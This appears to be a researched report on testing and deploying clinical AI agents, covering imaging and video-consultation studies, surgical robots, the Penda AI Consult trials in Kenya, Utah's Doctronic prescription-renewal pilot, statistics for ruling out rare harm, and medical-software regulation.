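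The accounts can't show how common such errors are. They came from surveys sent to 5,000 physicians, according to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, and people are more likely to report memorable mistakes. In research cited by *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, US physicians most often attributed diagnostic errors to testing (44%) and the doctor's assessment (32%). An agent that only reasons and orders tests could therefore address a large share of diagnostic errors.

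But the agent would depend on doctors' notes about the body, some of which may be untrue. Verghese and McGee point out that templates and copied text make it easy for a chart to record a full examination when the doctor did a hasty one or none. They describe patients admitted with "gastroenteritis" whose bowel was trapped in a hernia, which a radiologist noticed the next day. Feeling the groin would have revealed it. If the chart said "abdomen and groin normal", an agent would have good reason to make the same mistake.

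### Images, sounds and video

Software can take in some of this information without a doctor's description. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) found that models rivalled physicians at diagnosis from text but still struggled with images. The best agent handled the database tasks well in *HealthAgentBench*, a more recent test. The benchmark also includes 50 imaging tasks, in which an agent gets the image files and ordinary image-processing software and must decide where to look.

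| Task | What an agent must do to pass | Best result of six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Correct the planted errors in a draft report and leave no significant error | 6 of 10 |
| Chest CT | Label every listed abnormality correctly as present or absent | 3 of 10 |
| Knee MRI | Answer all six questions about a ligament and the cartilage | 2 of 10 |
| Tissue slide | Mark the area of tumour with an F1 of at least 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
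| Set of tissue slides | Pick out exactly the slides that contain tumour | 6 of 10 |

No agent had the best result in every row. The pass rules are strict, so the low scores understate how often the agents' individual answers were correct. An agent that answered each MRI question correctly 76% of the time, with errors falling at random, would pass about two tasks in ten. Still, a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a knee would want better than 76% accuracy.

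In the failed CT and MRI runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agents had opened the scans and inspected relevant slices but still disagreed with the reference answers. They seemed to have trouble recognising subtle abnormalities and combining evidence across slices, though the way the software presented the images may have contributed. Progress is fast, with Claude Opus 5 passing five of the ten tumour-area tasks and none of the ten MRI tasks, and Opus 5.5 passing nine tumour-area tasks and two MRI tasks. Each model attempted each task only once, and there were only ten tasks of each type, so a difference of one or two passes means little.

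Human readers aren't perfect either. Verghese and McGee report agreement between doctors of 0.38 to 0.58 on whether a chest X-ray shows an infiltrate, a patch that may be pneumonia, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For whether the neck veins are swollen, the range is 0.08 to 0.71. A second reader can check the same image, but can't check what another doctor felt when examining an abdomen. Still, the image files in *HealthAgentBench* exist only because somebody positioned each patient and took a usable scan.

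AI is less advanced at listening to the body. *StethoLM* (2026) presents a model that answers questions about heart and lung recordings with 47.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 31.9% when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the text. The right recording clearly helped, but the model achieved about two-thirds of its score without it. A language model graded the answers, and no expert clinician validated the grading. The researchers suggest using their model to support clinicians, not on its own.

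Live video is closer to an ordinary consultation. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, which talks to patients over a video call and guides them through simple examinations. They compared it with three primary care doctors and two other AI systems in 120 encounters, with ten junior doctors playing the patients in 20 outpatient scenarios. The researchers warn that written tests "can overestimate performance" by describing cues in words. Their system matched the primary care doctors in judging how urgently patients needed care, but the doctors did better overall on the criteria written for each case. Physical examination was one of the system's remaining weaknesses.

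Three months later, a related Google system did better. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, added video to the AMIE system and compared it with ten US primary care doctors on 100 scenarios. Twenty other doctors judged the consultations and rated AMIE as good as or better than the primary care doctors, including at observing and examining patients. In one examination, the patient holds both arms out and AMIE checks whether one drifts, which can be a sign of a stroke.

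This is strong evidence that an AI system can handle examinations that work over video, at least with trained actors. The doctors had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face. They therefore couldn't demonstrate movements to the patient, which may have hurt their performance. The study also excluded hospital inpatients, children, skin complaints and intimate examinations. AMIE still had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotion and very fast movements.

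Using actors limits the signs that a study can include. An actor can wince or let an arm sink, but can't produce a heart murmur or a rigid abdomen on request. When the video patient presses on their own abdomen, AMIE sees only the reaction. Some of the automated tests used during AMIE's development replaced even the visible signs with text. A simulated patient answered aloud, while the system received a caption describing the patient pressing on the lower right abdomen and wincing.

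### Robots that act on the body

A machine that treats a patient has to keep checking the effect of each movement it makes. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical AI that acts in the physical world, describes this as a closed loop of perception, decision and action. Written cases don't test this loop, because the model's answers don't change the patient's condition.

SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, has probably had the most advanced test of any surgical robot that learned by imitating people. One of its models takes camera images and outputs the next task, or a correction, in plain words. Another turns those words into movements of the surgical instruments. The robot performed the stage of gallbladder removal that involves clipping and cutting the duct and artery that lead to the organ. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders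 without a human taking over.

The pig gallbladders were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and a wrong cut couldn't have hurt anyone. The robot didn't have to open the abdomen or free the gallbladder from the liver. Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is reliable, since one that fails 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The experiment does show that a robot can carry out a long sequence of steps on real tissue and recover from its own small errors, which no written test could show.

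Saeidi and colleagues had already tested a different robot on living pigs in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis* (2022). The robot sewed together the cut ends of the pigs' intestines through small openings, and the researchers followed the animals for a week. A human operator chose among plans that the robot generated, and the robot then did most of the stitching by itself. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. This test was harder than SRT-H's in one respect, because the tissue was living, but sewing a bowel is a more repetitive task, and a person approved the plan.

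Robots have done more with people when the action is small and easy to stop. *A fully autonomous robotic ultrasound system for thyroid scanning* (Su et al., 2024) describes a robot that found and scanned the thyroid gland in human participants without help. The robot sensed how hard the probe was pressing and adjusted it accordingly, and its images were close in quality to those clinicians took by hand. The worst likely result of a poor scan is having to repeat it.

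Drawing blood carries a little more risk. Leipheimer and colleagues (2019) tested a device that a person holds against the forearm while it finds a vein with ultrasound and guides the needle in. It succeeded in 87% of 31 people, and in 97% of the 25 whose veins weren't difficult. Hospitals most need help with patients like the other six, whose veins were difficult. The Dutch company Vitestro has since obtained European certification for a blood-drawing robot, so the 2019 figures are probably out of date.

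Much of the 2026 research on surgical robots is about individual skills or how to train the robots in the first place. *Live Thread Reconstruction for Autonomous Manipulation* (2026) covers tracking a surgical thread so that a robot can handle it. *SurgVIL* (2026) tries to get more training material from openly available videos of operations, while *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to make robots learn from less data. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), the surgeon sews and the robot takes over an assistant's job of managing the loose thread. The paper claims only that this kind of help is feasible, but working beside a surgeon may be a more realistic first use than replacing one.

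None of these robots could give the woman her potassium tablets. A nurse has to find her on a busy ward, sit her up, get her to drink and notice if she starts to choke. This routine task requires little medical reasoning, but it needs perception, movement and quick reactions at once.

### An agent with human hands

An agent could be useful without a body. Radiologists and pathologists seldom touch the patients they diagnose, and family doctors settle many problems by phone or video. On a ward, a senior doctor often decides on treatment after hearing what a junior doctor found. An agent could work this way too, with a nurse or doctor examining the patient and carrying out the treatment. For the woman with low potassium, the nurse would do the physical work whether a doctor or an agent wrote the order.

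An agent might lead to better examinations. Most of the errors that Verghese and colleagues collected happened because nobody had done the examination, and software can keep requesting one. In simulated cases, MIRA requested examinations more often than the doctors did, but nobody had to spend time doing them. A nurse with six other patients might skip an examination that the agent requests, or rush it and pick "normal" from a menu.

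Shah and colleagues conclude that diagnostic AI of this kind is safest when it supports a doctor and patient together. That is sensible, but developers would then have to test the agent and a human as a pair, because the hospital would rely on both and their separate scores don't predict how well they will do together. In Bean and colleagues' experiment with the British public, the models did well alone, but the people using them did no better than the control group. A nurse would probably get more out of an agent than the public did, but researchers would have to measure how much more.

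The dizzy patient shows why the examiner's skill matters even if the agent reasons perfectly. Suppose a nurse who rarely checks eye movements reports "no stroke signs" for 10% of patients with strokes and 90% of patients without them. The likelihood ratio of that report is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, instead of the published 0.01. If a quarter of the patients have strokes, the chance of a stroke after a clear report is about 3.6%, not 0.3%. The record contains the same words whether or not the examiner is skilled, so an agent that trusted the published figure would clear patients whose risk of stroke was more than ten times what it expected.

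Speed limits what an agent and a person can do together. AMIE's video system has one component that keeps the conversation going and another that reasons more carefully, at most once every ten seconds. That is fast enough to guide a patient through an arm movement, but too slow to direct someone stopping a bleeding artery, who may have to act before the advice arrives. An agent could help with the preparation and the checks afterwards, but the person would have to perform the procedure alone.

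A good test of the agent and a staff member working together would use the staff who would work with the agent in practice, and patients with real physical signs. Researchers would randomly assign staff to examine patients with or without the agent's help, because comparing the pair only with the agent alone could hide cases in which its advice made a competent nurse perform worse. A second examiner, unaware of the first one's findings, would examine the same patients. Researchers could then tell whether a failure began with the wrong request, a poor examination, an incomplete report or a bad decision.

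Tests of how the nurse and the agent correct each other belong in a simulation, where researchers can plant errors safely. In one test, the nurse might report a soft abdomen in a patient whose pulse and blood pressure suggest internal bleeding, and the agent should ask for a second examination. In another, the agent might tell the nurse to sit up a patient who has just fainted, and the nurse should refuse.

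## Evidence from real patients and limited permission to act

Simulations can expose many of an agent's faults without endangering anyone, but eventually a hospital has to try the agent with real patients. It can do so gradually, giving the agent more permission to act as the evidence improves. Few clinical agents have progressed far through this process. In a short review published in November, Ardic (2026) found that the evidence still consists largely of technical tests and proofs of concept, with relatively little from routine care.

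### The ladder of evidence

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly in the order a cautious hospital would collect them. The second column refers to the six steps in the potassium case.

| Evidence | Steps of care it covers | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Finding the facts (in part) and deciding | The agent decides well about patients whose care is over |
| Sandbox | Also writing the order, and any checks the sandbox imitates | The agent can place the right order in an imitation system |
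| Silent mode | Finding the facts and deciding on live data, perhaps drafting the order | The agent copes with this hospital's current patients and records |
| A clinician approves each action | All six | The clinician and the agent together deliver acceptable care |
| Narrow autonomy | All six, for one task | The agent can do that task, within set limits, without prior approval |
| Randomised trial | All six, through their effect on the outcome | Using the agent changes how patients fare |

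In silent mode, a system runs on live hospital data, and staff record its outputs without using them in care. For the woman with low potassium, the agent would find the level of 3.2, choose a dose and draft an order while her doctor treated her as usual. Researchers could then compare the two orders to learn whether the agent can handle late results and local codes, but not whether its dose would have worked, because she received the doctor's dose. Patil and colleagues recommend silent testing before anyone uses a system for high-risk tasks such as dosing.

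When a clinician approves each action, all six steps take place, but the results depend on both the clinician and the agent. If the clinician corrects one order in ten, patients may do well even though the agent is wrong 10% of the time. The corrections are useful data only if the clinician reads the orders carefully, because a poor agent would appear to make no errors if the clinician approved everything.

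A randomised trial can test AI with any level of permission to act, because researchers can randomly assign clinicians or patients to any use of it. The large trial described below tested a tool that only gives advice. Patil and colleagues treat autonomy as a risk separate from the stakes of the task, and want hospitals to define which actions an agent may take, where a human must check them and whether staff can reverse them. For example, a doctor can cancel an order for potassium before the woman swallows the tablet, but can't reverse it afterwards.

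### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, did well in consultations with actors playing patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues then tried it with 100 real patients who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Up to five days before the visit, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

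A physician watched every conversation on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient became distressed or AMIE's replies might cause harm, but no physician had to stop one. After each chat, the same physician corrected any errors with the patient. This is good evidence that AMIE can take a history safely under close supervision, but not that it could do so alone.

Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions had included it in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists similar in quality and their treatment plans similarly appropriate and safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

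Neither the patients nor the clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so this part of the study was a small silent-mode test. In the study with actors, raters scored AMIE's plans well above the doctors', but AMIE had no such lead with real patients. The two studies used different versions of AMIE and different ratings. Also, unlike the doctors in the study with actors, those treating real patients could examine the ones who came in person and could read AMIE's conversation beforehand. AMIE's suggestions in that conversation may have improved the doctors' own diagnoses, so the comparison is not fully independent.

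The patients were also easier for a chatbot to handle than average patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints, patients whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a computer or similar device. The study had no control group, so it couldn't show whether AMIE made the visits better.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the record at each stage of a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a possible safety problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

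*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer per 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer per 14 visits). The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that the officers learned from the tool.

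The results are encouraging, but the reviewers judged the care from the notes, and AI Consult also prompts officers to write fuller notes. Some of the apparent improvement may have been better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers worked mainly for Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model. GPT-4.1's grades of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades, which is a reason to be careful with studies graded only by a language model.

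In a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

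After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while another contributed 24 control patients and 329 AI patients. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients, the unadjusted rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

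AI Consult clearly improved what the officers wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would consider the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. It would have looked successful in a test that graded only the written decisions. Patients' outcomes did not show the same improvement, possibly because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little room for improvement, and because two weeks may be too short to see the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

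The officers also didn't always follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix by itself.

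The trial also had a kind of software fault that a written test can't include. A configuration error in the record system temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. The researchers found and corrected the error.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her catch something she would normally have missed, but the tool couldn't have detected the sound.

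### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system handle prescriptions. The state can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and in January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic, which offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors.

Doctronic's application cited its own retrospective comparison with human clinicians. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covered 500 consecutive telehealth urgent-care visits. Doctronic's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's in 36.1% of cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and considered the rest equivalent. Those percentages are consistent with 97 visits, with reviewers preferring Doctronic's diagnosis in 35 and the clinician's in 9.

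Both of Doctronic's founders are among the researchers, and a language model did part of the grading. Despite its title, the study uses evidence from past visits, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder. The plans may have matched so often because many urgent-care complaints get the same treatment whatever their exact cause. The study also covers diagnosis of new complaints, while the pilot renews long-term drugs, where the main questions are whether the drug still works and whether it has begun to do harm.

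The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The system can't start a patient on a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in their health. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician.

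Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians check a sample of 5% to 10% each month. Pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI system and can refer any of them to a physician.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, according to state data reported by TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

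The agreement rate shows what the later phases would change. Out of 1,000 requests, Doctronic would recommend 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. They could stop all 65 if they reviewed every renewal in advance, but would see only about three to six if they reviewed a random sample of 5% to 10%. Most of these disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

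In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes letting AI approve refills unless a physician reviews them at the time, noting that a refill request may be when a doctor discovers that a patient is getting worse.

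State officials declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. Their answer addresses the first phase, but the board is mainly worried about the later ones.

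By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### What a narrow task removes

Doctronic's list includes furosemide, chlorthalidone and other diuretics that can lower potassium, but no potassium tablets. Suppose the woman with low potassium has gone home and asks Doctronic to renew her diuretic. The table compares this request with her treatment in hospital.

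| Step | Treating her low potassium in hospital | Renewing her diuretic through Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the facts | Search thousands of record entries | Ask her questions, read the label and check the database |
| 2. Decide | Choose a drug, dose and route, and look for the cause | Renew the drug or pass the request to a physician |
| 3. Write the order | Build a new order from the hospital's menu | Repeat the existing prescription |
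| 4. Pass the checks | Record system and hospital pharmacist | Local pharmacist |
| 5. Act on the body | A nurse gives the tablets and someone draws blood | She takes her own tablets |
| 6. Watch the result | Repeat the blood test within about a day | Wait for her next visit or complaint |

A prescription renewal avoids most of the difficulty of writing an order and requires no procedure. The system can also safely escalate when it is unsure. Renewals are therefore a much more sensible first use of autonomy than ordering intravenous potassium.

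However, the system has less information than a hospital agent. Surescripts can show that the woman has been collecting her diuretic, but not that her potassium was 3.2 last week. If her hospital doctor stopped the drug, the prescription might still appear active. Doctronic asks about recent illnesses and laboratory tests, but she may feel well and not know her potassium level.

Utah's AI office acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that missing information matters most in the care of long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. But it points out that doctors often approve refills from a queue without much review, and that most US states let pharmacists issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. Refusing a renewal can also harm a patient who then goes without the drug. These comparisons are fair, and the system can be useful without matching an ideal consultation.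 The state still needs to measure whether the system does at least as well as a doctor working through a refill queue.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full record or have a free telehealth appointment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. For chlorthalidone, it wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at about day 90 to check electrolytes, including potassium. These proposals would restore some of the missing monitoring, but the diuretic rule covers only chlorthalidone, so it wouldn't protect the woman if she takes furosemide.

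### Letting an agent hand over uncertain cases

Selective autonomy means letting an agent act alone on cases it is likely to get right and handing the rest to a clinician. It works only if there is a way to identify the agent's likely mistakes without knowing the correct answer.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested whether repeated runs could do this. Their agent used an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It diagnosed each of 551 past cases from the MIRA dataset five times, with a language model playing the patient, and the researchers scored how consistent its diagnoses were.

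With a consistency threshold of 0.90, the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%) and was right in 98.9% of them, making three errors. It made 52 errors across all 551 cases, so the other 49 went to a clinician, along with 230 cases it had diagnosed correctly. The clinician would still have about half the work, but the agent's accuracy on the cases it kept would be much higher than its overall 91%.

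Consistency also predicted errors better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Given one correct and one incorrect case chosen at random, consistency would rank the correct one higher 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the probabilities.

The method can't detect an agent that makes the same mistake every time, as systems sometimes did on *CliniCARE-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues' cases covered only seven common diseases, which may make consistency more informative. Some of the remaining errors may not have been real errors. In one case the agent consistently diagnosed an inflamed fatty tag on the bowel, as the radiologist had, but the hospital's billing code was for diverticulitis because no code existed for the actual condition.

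With real patients, a hospital would also have to change the procedure, because someone with severe abdominal pain could not go through five separate interviews as the simulated patient could. Staff might collect the answers once and repeat only the later reasoning, which would probably reveal fewer inconsistencies. The study measured diagnoses from past records, so 98.9% isn't a success rate for orders or treatment.

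### How many patients it takes to rule out rare harm

In MIRA's safety check, a physician found no serious drug interactions in the prescriptions for 56 patients. If the true rate were 1% of patients, there would still be a 57% chance of seeing none in 56. To find the highest rate that fits the result, let p be the true rate and n the number of patients. The chance of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the patients' risks are the same and independent of one another. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

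(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 56 patients, the exact formula puts the rate of serious interactions below 5.2% with 95% confidence. That is about one patient in 20, which is far too weak a guarantee for a hospital. The table applies the rule to larger numbers. The two Doctronic rows are hypothetical and assume that no serious harm occurs.

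| Patients without an event | Highest compatible rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | About 5% | Serious interactions in MIRA's prescriptions |
| 100 | 3% | Safety stops during AMIE's conversations |
| 250 | 1.2% | Serious harm in Doctronic's first phase |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Serious harm in Doctronic's first two phases |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |

Even a rate of one serious harm per 1,000 patients could be too high for a busy system. At that rate, an agent that handled 100 patients a day would seriously harm someone about every ten days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 patients if no serious harm occurs during testing, and about 4,700 if one does.

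These figures also assume that someone notices each event and that the company doesn't change the model during the test. In Doctronic's first phase, a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient, so 250 patients without harm would mostly be evidence about the physician and the AI together. The number of dangerous renewals the physician stopped would be better evidence about the AI alone. In silent mode, a hospital can review 3,000 draft orders for dangerous mistakes without exposing any patient to them.

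Comparing the safety of an agent with that of ordinary care takes a very large number of patients, because serious harm is rare with or without AI. The Penda trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths among almost 10,000 patients, and reviewers linked none of them to the AI tool being tested, AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the tool is as safe as usual care. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

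### Rules for software that advises and software that acts

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the reasons for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. An agent that sends orders without review or a chatbot that advises patients directly would have trouble meeting these conditions.

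Prescribing also raises a legal question, because state and federal laws reserve it for licensed professionals. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

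Most of the specific requirements for Doctronic's renewals come from its agreement with Utah. The company must follow the three phases, report to the state every month and disclose any harm it learns of. Patients can still sue. The state's AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

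The European Union is stricter about advice. Under its Medical Device Regulation, medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale, even if a doctor makes the final decision. The requirements increase if a wrong decision could cause serious injury or death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including logging and human oversight, but these don't apply yet.
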